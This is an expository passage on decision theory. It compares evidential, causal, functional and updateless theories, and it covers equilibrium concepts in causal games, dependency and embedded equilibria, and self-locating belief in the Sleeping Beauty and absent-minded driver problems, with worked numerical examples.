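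*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes a case in which participants who know their own policy can deduce the prediction. Half of the participants take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart, and forecasts each person's likelier choice, is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has decided on 0.8 can deduce that the forecast was one box, so it will be right if they take one box and wrong if they take two. The million is there either way, so even an evidential decision theorist should take both boxes for the extra thousand.

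For Neal, this is no longer a proper Newcomb problem, because he requires that nothing a participant knows changes the forecast's reliability given the act. Nozick's original version avoided the issue because the predictor left the box empty for anyone who randomised.

The effect can also occur without randomising. Neal takes another example from a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a philosophy student on a game show. The oracle has asked her only whether she is a philosophy student. If she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about its contents. In practice, how far evidential and causal decision theory disagree depends on how much the agent knows about itself and about the predictor's method.

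*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a learning agent that evaluates whole policies. A predictor reads the agent's policy and, at 75% accuracy, forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the policy's probability of one-boxing. The boxes hold $1 and $10, so one-boxing is the better policy when the accuracy exceeds 55%. The agent computes the value of each policy on a grid, picks the best and draws an act from it. It consistently chose the optimal policy at the accuracies tested. Infra-Bayesian agents plan for the worst case among hypotheses to which they cannot assign probabilities. Here the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so its success seems to come from evaluating whole policies rather than from worst-case reasoning.

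The same pattern appears in Dorothea's problem, where a one-shot defection gains 2 but switching from always cooperating to always defecting leaves her at 25/12. If she is evenly unsure which of those two policies she has, conditioning on the act also gives 25/12 for each act. If she knows that she tosses a fair coin, conditioning on the act gives 0.75 for cooperating and 2.75 for defecting, which is again a gain of 2.

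### What the agent has already seen

In the cases so far, the agent observes nothing before choosing. MacDermott and colleagues also consider a variant in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and it puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that sees the million and conditions on this compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, so under both evidential and causal decision theory, it should take both boxes.

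Agents that choose this way seldom see the million. Their expected winnings are 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent that would leave the thousand if it saw a full box, but take it otherwise, has expected winnings of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010.

To get the larger sum without a binding commitment, an agent must choose a policy instead of an act and must leave its observation out of the calculation. Choosing a policy does not help if the agent still conditions on the full box, because the million then counts as certain whichever policy it chooses. MacDermott and colleagues call theories that meet both requirements updateless. Combining this distinction with the choice between conditioning, physical intervention and logical intervention gives six theories.

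| Theory | Calculation | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Given the act and observation | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Given do(act) and the observation | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | Given do(act) and the observation, logical reading | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | Given the policy | One box | One box | Cooperate |
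| Updateless causal | Given do(policy) | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | Given do(policy), logical reading | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An agent following updateless causal decision theory takes one box but still defects against its twin, because in a physical causal graph the agent's policy affects the predictor's forecast but not the twin's policy. Switching from acts to policies therefore does not by itself produce cooperation.

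Updateful functional theory seems to have first appeared in this taxonomy. It reverses the arrow between policy and act, so that setting the act changes the policy, which in turn changes the forecast. Updateless evidential theory agrees with functional theory in all three problems, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute. The two seem to disagree only in cases that some philosophers regard as badly defined. Updateless evidential theory also does not need a theory of logical causation.

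Act-level and policy-level conditioning both disagree with the do-operator in Newcomb's problem, but this isn't true in general. A blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein, which MacDermott and colleagues call XOR Blackmail, is a counterexample. An investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the investor perfectly, sends a letter asking for $100 million in just two cases: there is no scandal and the investor would pay, or there is a scandal and the investor would refuse. The letter explains this whole setup.

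Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing is evidence that there is one. Conditioning on the act gives a loss of $100 million for paying and $150 million for refusing, so it recommends paying. Under do(act), paying has no effect on the scandal and wastes $100 million.

Conditioning on the policy favours refusing to pay here, as does the do-operator. An investor with a policy of paying receives the letter 99.6% of the time, and its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. An investor with a policy of refusing loses money only from the scandal, with an expected loss of $0.6 million. An agent that conditions on having received the letter ignores the policy's effect on how often the letter comes.

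### Acts in sequence

An agent that acts repeatedly could condition on its next act or on everything it plans to do. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define a theory for each. In their model, the agent alternates between acting and observing, and a hidden state of the world may influence both what it does and what it sees. An agent following action-evidential theory updates its beliefs about the hidden state on its next act only, while one following policy-evidential theory updates on its whole future plan, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

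A parasite that makes people fond of cats illustrates the difference. Stroking a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but infected people are more likely to do it, so an evidential agent refrains to avoid evidence that it is infected. In the sequential version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may meet a kitten later. A policy-evidential agent notes at the outset that it would not stroke a kitten, takes this as a sign of health, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent has no such evidence until a kitten appears, so it goes to the doctor. A causal agent goes to the doctor and strokes the kitten.

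Causal theory has only one sequential version. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all the agent's future acts at once gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next act alone. Write h for the history so far, s for the hidden state and e for the next observation. The do-operator deletes the term for each future act from the joint probability. What remains is the probability of the hidden state given the history, multiplied by the probability of each observation in turn. Summing over all the observations after e removes their terms, since the probabilities at each step add up to 1. This leaves

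P(e | h, do(all future acts)) = Σₛ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, next act).

Later acts no longer appear because they cannot affect an earlier observation and, as interventions, are not evidence about the hidden state. The agent can evaluate a whole plan one intervention at a time by applying the result at each step.

Despite this theorem, do(act) and do(policy) can differ in the graphs of MacDermott and colleagues, where "policy" has a broader meaning. For Everitt and colleagues, intervening on a policy means setting a series of acts. Their graph has no separate policy variable for a predictor to read, and the forecast is part of the hidden state, which the intervention doesn't change.

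Suppose a predictor with 75% accuracy examines the agent's policy on New Year's Eve and then fills a year's worth of boxes. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 a day more than one-boxing if we set every act of the year, but one-boxing is worth $499,000 a day more if we set the policy before the examination.

A sequential causal agent also differs from one evaluating a one-shot change. It plans to act optimally later, instead of assuming it will follow an existing policy. It also treats its past acts as evidence about the hidden state, but not its present or future acts. In the model of Cooper and colleagues, the policies are given from the start, so past acts provide no further evidence.

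Everitt and colleagues identify a weakness in the causal version. Two models can assign the same probabilities to everything the agent does and observes while dividing the uncertainty differently between the hidden state and later chance events. Evidential theories rank the agent's options the same way in both models, but causal theory may not. If there is only one possible hidden state, causal and action-evidential theory always agree. The analyst therefore has to decide which uncertainties the act does not affect, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for doing so.

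### When the intervention happens

Cooper and colleagues compute ex ante expected utility by conditioning on the policy. A causal theorist would prefer to intervene on the policy, and must then choose when the intervention takes place. In their example, a predictor works from the agent's genes. If the agent imagines committing itself to one-boxing at any time after its birth, the commitment has no effect on the prediction, and two-boxing remains better by $1,000. An intervention before birth that changed the genes themselves would favour one-boxing by $499,000 if the predictor were 75% accurate.

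The evidential calculation favours one-boxing by $499,000 from either date, as long as the agent learns nothing relevant between them. The causal calculation gives the same result when the date is early enough for all the dependence to be causal.

The timing of a choice affects what an agent would pay for. In another case from Everitt and colleagues, an agent can spend $300,000 on a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking two boxes. An evidential agent expects to take one box anyway, so it does not sign. A causal agent signs before the forecast but not after it, when the contract would only lose it money. Even if the predictor is right only 75% of the time, signing beforehand has an expected payoff of $750,000 − $300,000 = $450,000, against $251,000 without the contract.

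Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure once before somebody copies it and once after, and then plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Before the copying, a causal agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that opportunity, it declines the second, because rewriting itself can no longer affect the copy's decision. Its preferences are the same at both times. A causal theorist can reply that the advice should change because what is in the agent's power has changed. Soares and Fallenstein regard the shift as a defect because others can exploit it.

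In their example, a blackmailer has the agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost the blackmailer and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The blackmailer will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent can bind itself to refuse before the blackmailer decides, but the blackmailer predicts its behaviour from the original code, and nothing the agent does now can causally affect what that code implies. So at any time after the code was written, binding itself appears useless to a causal agent, or even harmful, since it would have to refuse to pay even if the virus were released.

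On the logical reading, the blackmailer will work through the agent's code and find that the agent decides to bind itself, so binding itself prevents the attack regardless of when the agent commits.

### Varying the decision theory

Sjölander goes one level higher and evaluates an intervention on the decision theory that an agent follows. He imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to adopt a theory, perhaps through education, and ranks theories by the average utility that would result. By this measure he defends a new theory called personal decision theory (PDT). It tells each agent to choose the act, not the policy, that would be best for that agent, whereas his version of causal decision theory uses the average effect in the population.

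Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking, with a utility of 1 for the better option and 0 for the worse. If everybody decides based on the average effect, everybody smokes and the average utility is 0.6. If everybody follows PDT and knows which option is better for them, the average utility is 1.

Sjölander proves that PDT is optimal by his measure under two assumptions. Agents must have correct beliefs about whatever quantity they maximise under their theory, and the choice of theory must affect utility only through the act. The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect which theory an agent follows, because the theory then affects the contents of the box other than through the act.

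PDT and causal theory both recommend taking two boxes, while evidential theory recommends taking one if the predictor is accurate enough. Whether followers of causal or evidential theory earn more depends on how much more often the predictor would expect two-boxing if the population followed causal theory instead of evidential theory. With the usual payoffs, followers of causal theory earn more only if this difference is below 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor is right 75% of the time about followers of either theory, the difference is 50 points, and followers of evidential theory earn $499,000 more on average. If the theory has no effect on the prediction, followers of causal theory earn $1,000 more on average.

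The assumption about correct beliefs is also much more demanding for PDT than for evidential or causal decision theory. Evidential and causal agents need to be right only about averages, whereas a PDT agent must know exactly what it would get from each act. In Newcomb's problem, it must know what is in the opaque box.

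## When the other agents choose their own response

So far, the other agents have responded to the agent's policy by a fixed rule, whether or not the response is good for them. Agents with their own aims, such as rivals and customers, are called players in game theory. A player's best response is a policy with the highest expected utility for that player, given everyone else's policies.

An analyst can predict a dependant from the dependence function and the agent's policy alone. Predicting a player also requires knowing the player's payoffs and what the player has found out, since a player can't react to a change of policy without learning of it. Even then, the player may have several best responses, and the problem may not specify which one the player will choose.

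### Changes that the others can see

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends causal graphs to games. As in the graphs of MacDermott and colleagues, each decision has a policy variable above it. Arrows also run between the policies, because players choose their policies in light of each other's. A pre-policy intervention comes before the players choose, so they can adapt to it, and the analyst computes its effect by changing the game and then solving it. A post-policy intervention leaves the policies as they were, so the analyst solves the game before changing it.

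Their main example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's utility, and going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm can see whether the worker has a degree, but not whether the worker is lazy. It gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. In one equilibrium, every worker goes to university and the firm hires only graduates, so the worker's expected utility is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

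Suppose a lottery now sends half of all workers to university at random. If the firm does not know this, it still hires only graduates, and the worker's expected utility falls to ½ × 3.5 + ½ × 0 = 1.75. If the firm learns of the lottery before choosing its policy, it knows that a degree no longer indicates hard work. Hiring any applicant is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5 to the firm, and rejecting one is worth −0.5, so it hires everyone. The worker's expected utility is then 5 − ½ × 1.5 = 4.25. The lottery lowers the worker's expected utility by 1.75 if it is secret and raises it by 0.75 if it is public.

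Hammond and colleagues point out that the distinction concerns what the players know, not the order of events. If nobody else has heard of a commitment that the agent made a year ago, it has only post-policy effects.

A game may also have several equilibria, in which case the answer is a set of values. In another equilibrium of the job market, no worker goes to university and the firm hires applicants without degrees. The firm never meets a graduate, so it loses nothing by having any policy at all towards graduates. If somebody secretly sends the worker to university, the worker's expected utility can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5, depending on that policy. (Hammond and colleagues list only the two ends of this range.)

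An analyst who assumes that the players are in equilibrium cannot condition on a policy that no equilibrium includes, such as the lottery in the job market game. The analyst can still impose that policy by intervention.

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, allow for changes that only some players can see. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob normally both defect and serve two years each. Suppose the authorities decide to free both if both cooperate, but tell only Alice. Mutual cooperation now looks like a second equilibrium to her, but Bob still defects. If she tosses a coin to choose, half the time she cooperates and serves five years while Bob goes free, and half the time they both serve two. Their expected total is 4.5 years, compared with 4 before the offer.

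A one-shot change intervenes on a single act after the agents' policies are set, so the other agents can react to that act only as their existing policies prescribe.

### Nash equilibrium and commitment

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the others' policies. To test for one, the analyst checks whether any player's deviation would increase that player's utility while the others' policies stay fixed. If everyone acts only once, this means evaluating one-shot changes for each player by that player's own utility. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium*, write the test with the do-operator. Their players are unsure which causal model is correct, so each averages the effects of do(own act) over the possible models while keeping the others' acts fixed.

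The two tests can differ when a player acts more than once. Under Nash's test, a player can change its whole policy, whereas a one-shot change alters a single act. If a player gains only by changing two acts together, changing the first alone may look useless.

A game that Mishra and colleagues take from Letchford and Conitzer shows how much can depend on holding the other player fixed. The leader chooses T or B, the follower chooses L or R, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

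| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T gives the leader 1 more than B whatever the follower does, and the follower's best response to T is L. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore T and L, which gives the leader 2. If the leader makes a one-shot change to B while the follower still plays L, the leader gets 1 instead of 2.

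If the leader instead commits to B and the follower learns of it before choosing, the follower plays R. The leader then gets 3 and the follower 2, so both do better than in the equilibrium. A secret commitment to B is worth only 1 to the leader, the same as the one-shot change. (The text of the paper gives 2 for this case, but the payoffs imply 1.)

The leader can do even better by committing to a mixed policy. If the leader plays T with probability p, then L is worth p to the follower and R is worth 2(1 − p). The follower prefers R when p is below 2/3 and L when p is above it. The leader's expected payoff is 3 + p if the follower plays R and 1 + p if the follower plays L.

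| Probability of T | Value of L to the follower | Value of R to the follower | Follower's reply | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | R | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | R | 3.5 |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 | R | 3.66 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | L | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | L | 2 |

When p is exactly 2/3, the follower is indifferent. Mishra and colleagues assume that the follower then plays R, so 2/3 is the best commitment and gives the leader about 3.67. If the follower played L there instead, no commitment would be best, because the leader could always gain by moving p closer to 2/3 from below.

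An analyst could treat the follower as a dependant who plays R with probability F(p). F would be 1 when p is below 2/3 and 0 when p is above it, and the follower's payoffs would not determine its value at 2/3. A best-response map can therefore be a discontinuous dependence function, even when each player has only two acts. Theodora's dependence function, by contrast, changes smoothly with Dorothea's policy.

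None of these commitments passes the test of one-shot changes, because T still gives the leader 1 more than B once the follower has chosen. A leader who announces a probability of 2/3 and then plays T for certain gains 1/3 on average, if the follower does not foresee the change. The announcement is credible only if something prevents the leader from breaking it, or if the follower can observe the leader's actual policy.

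### Correlated equilibrium

Players can also coordinate through a shared source of signals. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a device draws a combination of acts at random and privately recommends an act to each player. No player can gain by disobeying if the others obey.

At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees green can infer that the cross traffic has red and will stop. But a driver who is considering running a red light should still expect the cross traffic to go on green, because disobeying does not change the other drivers' signals or their policy of obeying them. The driver therefore updates on the signal first and then evaluates a one-shot change in the usual way.

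Correlation of this kind cannot produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. When the device signals both players to cooperate, each expects the other to do so and can get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. A player also gets 1 more by defecting when the other player defects, so no set of signals can make it worthwhile to follow a recommendation to cooperate.

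### Embedded equilibrium

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, propose an equilibrium in which a player considering a deviation may expect the others to behave differently too. Their agents predict their own acts along with everything else. They define a "universe" as a complete hypothesis about the agent's own policy, the other agents' policies and the rest of the environment. In a repeated game, the players' acts in any one round are independent within each universe. But an agent that is unsure which universe it is in can use act-level conditioning, treating its own act as evidence about which one it is in and therefore about the other agents.

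An agent cannot condition on an act that it is certain not to take. For such acts, Meulemans and colleagues supply a dependency distribution, q, which assigns probabilities to the universes that are possible given how the agents are related. Agents may be related because they share genes, for example, or because a designer has made them all run the same program. The distribution is part of the game's description, and all the players know it.

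Write ν for the actual distribution of acts, a for the agent's act and b for the others' acts. The agent mixes a small proportion ε of q into ν and conditions on a:

P(b | a) = [(1 − ε) ν(a, b) + ε q(a, b)] / [(1 − ε) ν(a) + ε q(a)].

Then ε shrinks to zero. If the agent sometimes takes the act, ν(a) is positive, the terms with q vanish and the result is ν(b | a). If the agent never takes it, the terms with ν are zero, ε cancels and the result is q(b | a). The agent therefore uses the actual policies to evaluate acts it might take and the dependency distribution q to evaluate acts it never takes. In an embedded equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response under these probabilities, and q must allow the combination of policies the players actually have.

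Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperate, and q allows only universes in which they act alike. Cooperating is worth 2. Defecting has probability zero, so each player evaluates it using q, expects the other to defect too, and values it at 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because defecting is worth 3 when the other player's policy is held fixed.

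Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even if the players don't always match. If q gives a probability d that the other player also defects, defecting is worth d × 1 + (1 − d) × 3 = 3 − 2d, so mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as d is at least 1/2. (The definition requires q to give every combination of acts some probability, so d must be below 1.) If the dependency distribution makes the players nearly certain to match, mutual defection is not an embedded equilibrium, because a player would expect nearly 2 from switching to cooperation.

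However, cooperation depends on neither player having any chance of defecting. Suppose that each cooperates with probability 0.99, independently of the other. Both acts now have positive probability, so q plays no part. Because of the same screening-off effect as in Newcomb's problem, the other player cooperates with probability 0.99 whichever act a player takes, which makes cooperating worth 1.98 and defecting 2.98. The same argument rules out every policy that mixes the two acts.

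Another weakness is that at an equilibrium the players never observe whether q is right, because it concerns acts that they never take. The result also depends mostly on the choice of q. If, under q, the other player's act stays the same after a deviation, every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium, including mutual defection. The example shows that cooperation is stable if twins accept a particular view of what defecting would indicate, but it doesn't show whether they should accept that view.

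In a repeated version of the game, the agents learn how similar they are. Two identical agents each initially believe with probability α that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise that the other's policy is an independent draw from a large set of deterministic policies. They care only about the current round. Cooperating is worth 1 more than defecting if the other is a copy and 1 less if it isn't, so an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

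Let m be the prior probability that a policy from the set would have produced the agent's acts so far, and let α be the prior probability that the other player is a copy. A history in which both players always acted alike has probability m if they are copies and m² if their policies are independent. Given such a history, the probability that the other player is a copy is therefore α/(α + (1 − α)m), which exceeds 1/2 when α > m/(1 + m).

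As an invented example, suppose α is 0.2 and m falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over three rounds of mutual defection. The probability that the other agent is a copy then rises from 20% to 33%, 45% and 56%, so both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. If α is too small, they defect forever. This can happen because the set includes a policy of always defecting, which keeps m above zero, so the evidence that they are copies may never become strong enough.

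A one-shot change would give a different result from the one these agents expect. If an experimenter forced one agent to defect after cooperation had begun, the other would still cooperate in that round, because it chooses based on past rounds, and the first agent would get a payoff of 3. Both would then know that they had acted differently after the same history, which exact copies with deterministic policies cannot do, so they would abandon the copy hypothesis and defect from then on.

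### Dependency equilibria and translucent players

Meulemans and colleagues took part of their idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who defined dependency equilibria to justify cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's acts in which each act a player might take has the highest expected payoff for that player, conditional on taking it. Spohn (2007) compares dependency equilibria with Nash and correlated equilibria in *Dependency Equilibria*.

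For example, suppose that both players cooperate with probability 21/32, both defect with probability 5/32, and each defects alone with probability 3/32. A player who cooperates can expect the other to cooperate with probability 7/8, so the expected payoff of cooperating is 7/8 × 2 = 1.75. A player who defects can expect the other to defect with probability 5/8, so the expected payoff of defecting is 5/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 3 = 1.75. This is a dependency equilibrium because both acts have the same conditional expected payoff.

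It is not an embedded equilibrium, because embedded equilibria require the players' actual policies to be independent of each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every dependency equilibrium becomes a version of embedded equilibrium if a device recommends acts to the players. The players then obey their recommendations, and q specifies what each player would infer from its own disobedience.

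Spohn's definition also covers acts of probability zero, by taking a limit of distributions in which every act has positive probability. According to *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025), a slightly stricter treatment of these acts would exclude some Nash equilibria, whereas Spohn's includes all of them, at least when there are two players with two acts each.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass explain the link between the players differently in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), where a player who considers switching strategies thinks that the others may detect the intention and switch too. In *Translucent Players* (2016), Capraro and Halpern let a player's beliefs about the others depend on both the strategy the player intended and the one the player switches to. The intended strategy is a best response if its expected payoff, given the player's beliefs when keeping to it, is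 at least as high as that of each alternative, given the player's beliefs when switching to that alternative.

Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the other player will detect an intended defection with probability d and defect in return. As in the embedded equilibrium, defecting is worth 3 − 2d, so cooperation is a best response if d is at least 1/2. Here, however, d is the chance that the other player sees a leak, such as a guilty expression, in time to respond. The general model does not limit what players may believe would happen if they switched. Halpern and Pass also consider a restricted version in which these beliefs must be within a distance ε of the player's actual beliefs. Cooperation with the payoffs above then requires ε to be at least 1/2, so the players must be fairly easy to read.

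### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist can accept translucent players. If the other player can see an intention to defect and react to it, the reaction is an effect of forming the intention. The theorist will object to counting a correlation when there is no such influence, as with twins in separate cells. If one twin defected instead of cooperating, the other would still cooperate. The dependency distribution describes what a twin would infer about the other on learning that it had itself defected, not what its defection would cause.

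In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn (2003) concedes that dependency equilibria seem to conflict with ordinary ideas about causation. He replies that agents should include their own decisions in their causal picture of the situation. In *From Nash to Dependency Equilibria*, he distinguishes the players' acts from the decisions behind them. Games of this kind require the acts to be causally independent, but the decisions might still be causally connected. He uses the same approach to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

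This reply works best when the players' deliberations influence each other, as when they talk beforehand. It seems weaker for two isolated machines running the same program. The program is a common cause of both decisions, and neither decision affects the other, so the causal theorist can raise the same objection about decisions instead of acts. A later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, keeps the players' choices causally independent and gives up only the assumption that they are probabilistically independent. This avoids any claim of hidden influence, but the causal theorist can still say that the correlation is irrelevant to what a player should do.

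Meulemans and colleagues reply that holding the other player fixed is also an assumption, and that it can be inaccurate when the agents are similar. Two copies of a deterministic program cannot act differently in the same situation, so if only one defects, they are not both working copies. A causal theorist can accept this, since a one-shot change alters one machine's output and not its program. An experimenter who switched that output would measure a payoff of 3, and one who installed a defecting program in both machines would measure 1. The causal theorist uses the first experiment to decide how a twin should choose, while defenders of the correlated equilibria think the second is closer to the choice a twin actually faces.

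## How to weigh the states an agent might be in

Some agents also do not know which state they are in. If two machines run the same program in identical rooms, neither can tell which of the two it is. Someone who wakes with no memory of earlier wakings cannot tell which waking this is. A one-shot change has a definite value in each state, but these agents do not know which of those values applies.

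Unless the gain from a change is the same in every state, as it was for Dorothea, the agent has to average. Cooper and colleagues define the expected utility of action a as

E[u | do(a), π₀] = Σₛ P(s | π₀) × Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where P(s | π₀) is the agent's probability for being in state s now. The inner sum is the value of the one-shot change in state s, and the outer sum averages these values. The change still happens only once, in whichever state the agent is really in.

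The formula works with any self-locating beliefs, so the agent also needs a rule for forming them. Cooper and colleagues require that the rule ignore the utilities. Otherwise an agent could justify almost any act by deciding that it was probably in the state where that act has the highest utility. In the simplest case, everyone the agent might be is an exact copy with the same policy and observations. It is harder to say whether an agent should also think that it might be a predictor or a dissimilar twin.

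### Thirding and halfing

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made well known in 2000, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday. A drug makes her forget each waking. When she wakes, what probability should she give to the coin having landed heads?

*Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) quotes Elga's short arguments for the two common answers. The halfer argues that Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, knew that she would wake, and has learned nothing since, so the probability should still be 1/2. The thirder argues that if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads, so the probability of heads on any one waking should be 1/3.

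Generalised Thirding extends the second argument to other problems. The probability of being in a state is the expected number of visits to it, divided by the expected number of visits to all the states the agent might be in:

P(s | π₀) = E[visits to s | π₀] / Σₛ′ E[visits to s′ | π₀].

For Beauty, the expected number of visits to each of the three possible wakings is 1/2, so each gets a probability of 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) proposed this rule in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* and called it consistency. They also described a halfing rule, Z-consistency, and did not claim to know which was right.

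*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld et al., 2023) calls the halfing rule Generalised Double Halving. The rule assigns probabilities to histories, which are complete courses of play. A history in which the agent never reaches its present situation gets probability zero. Any other history gets its original probability divided by the probability of reaching the situation at least once. A history gets no extra weight for reaching the situation twice. To assign probabilities to which visit this is, the agent divides each history's probability equally among the visits in that history.

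David Lewis was also a halfer. He agreed with the double halfer about what Beauty should believe when she wakes, but disagreed about what she should believe if somebody then tells her it is Monday.

| Rule | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, once she knows it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis's halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halving | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

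When Beauty learns that it is Monday, Lewis rules out Tuesday and rescales the remaining probabilities, which raises heads to 2/3. This is awkward because the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and Beauty would then assign 2/3 to heads on a fair toss that hasn't happened yet. The double halfer instead updates the probabilities of the two histories, heads and tails. Both contain a Monday waking, so each keeps its probability of 1/2.

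In Sleeping Beauty, the coin alone determines how often she wakes. In other problems, how often the agent visits a state depends on what it does, so the probability it assigns to being in state s, P(s | π₀), depends on π₀, the policy it expects to follow.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example has this feature. A driver in a bar is planning the journey home along a motorway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, with utility 0. The second leads home, with utility 4. A driver who takes neither ends up at a motel, with utility 1. The two exits look the same, and at either one the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed the other.

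Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. A driver who plans to exit takes the first exit and gets 0, so the better plan is to continue, which yields 1. A driver following this plan passes both junctions, so on reaching one, the driver thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, and exiting seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. The plan now looks wrong, even though nothing has happened that the driver did not foresee in the bar. But if the driver decides to exit and realises that they would have decided the same at any earlier junction, then this must be the first junction, and exiting is a mistake.

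Randomising removes the circle. If the driver continues with probability p at each junction, the chance of getting home is p(1 − p) and the chance of the motel is p². The ex ante expected utility is therefore

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

Its slope is 4 − 6p, so the best policy is p = 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

The driver always reaches the first junction and reaches the second with probability p, so the expected number of visits is 1 + p. For a driver at a junction, Generalised Thirding gives the probabilities in the table, and the other columns show the value of each one-shot act.

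| | Probability | Continue this once | Exit this once |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 1/(1 + p) | p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p | 0 |
| Second junction | p/(1 + p) | 1 | 4 |

Continuing is better by 4 − 3p at the first junction and worse by 3 at the second. On average it is better by

[(4 − 3p) − 3p] / (1 + p) = (4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

This is zero at p = 2/3, the policy chosen in the bar. The driver then thinks there is a 3/5 chance of being at the first junction, and continuing and exiting are each worth 8/5, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. If p is below 2/3, the driver does better to continue now, and if p is above 2/3, the driver does better to exit.

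The numerator, here 4 − 6p, is always the slope of the ex ante utility. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that in every problem of this kind, an agent whose beliefs follow Generalised Thirding cannot gain from a one-shot change if its policy is best ex ante.

### One junction or both

The result depends on supposing that the driver's choice affects only the present junction. The driver might instead reason that the two junctions look the same, so that whatever seems right here will seem right there. Let q be the probability of continuing that the driver is now considering for this junction and any later one. Let α be the probability that this is the first junction, which the driver still works out from the expected policy p. The value of q is then

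α × (4q − 3q²) + (1 − α) × (4 − 3q),

since a driver at the second junction gets 1 with probability q and 4 otherwise. Setting the slope to zero gives α(4 − 6q) − 3(1 − α) = 0, or q = (7α − 3)/(6α). A driver who left the bar with the best plan has α = 3/5, and now wants to continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3.

To find where this driver settles, we set q = p and α = 1/(1 + p). The equation becomes 4 − 6p − 3p = 0, so p = 4/9. This is Piccione and Rubinstein's solution, which they state as exiting with probability 5/9. Seen from the bar, this policy is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 1.25 the driver would get by tossing a fair coin at each junction.

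The method does badly because it counts the second junction twice. A driver at the first junction already counts the later choice as a consequence of the present one, and Thirding then gives the second junction additional weight, so the driver exits too often. Letting the beliefs change with q reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The driver then maximises (8q − 6q²)/(1 + q) and chooses a q of about 0.53, which gives an expected payoff of about 1.28.

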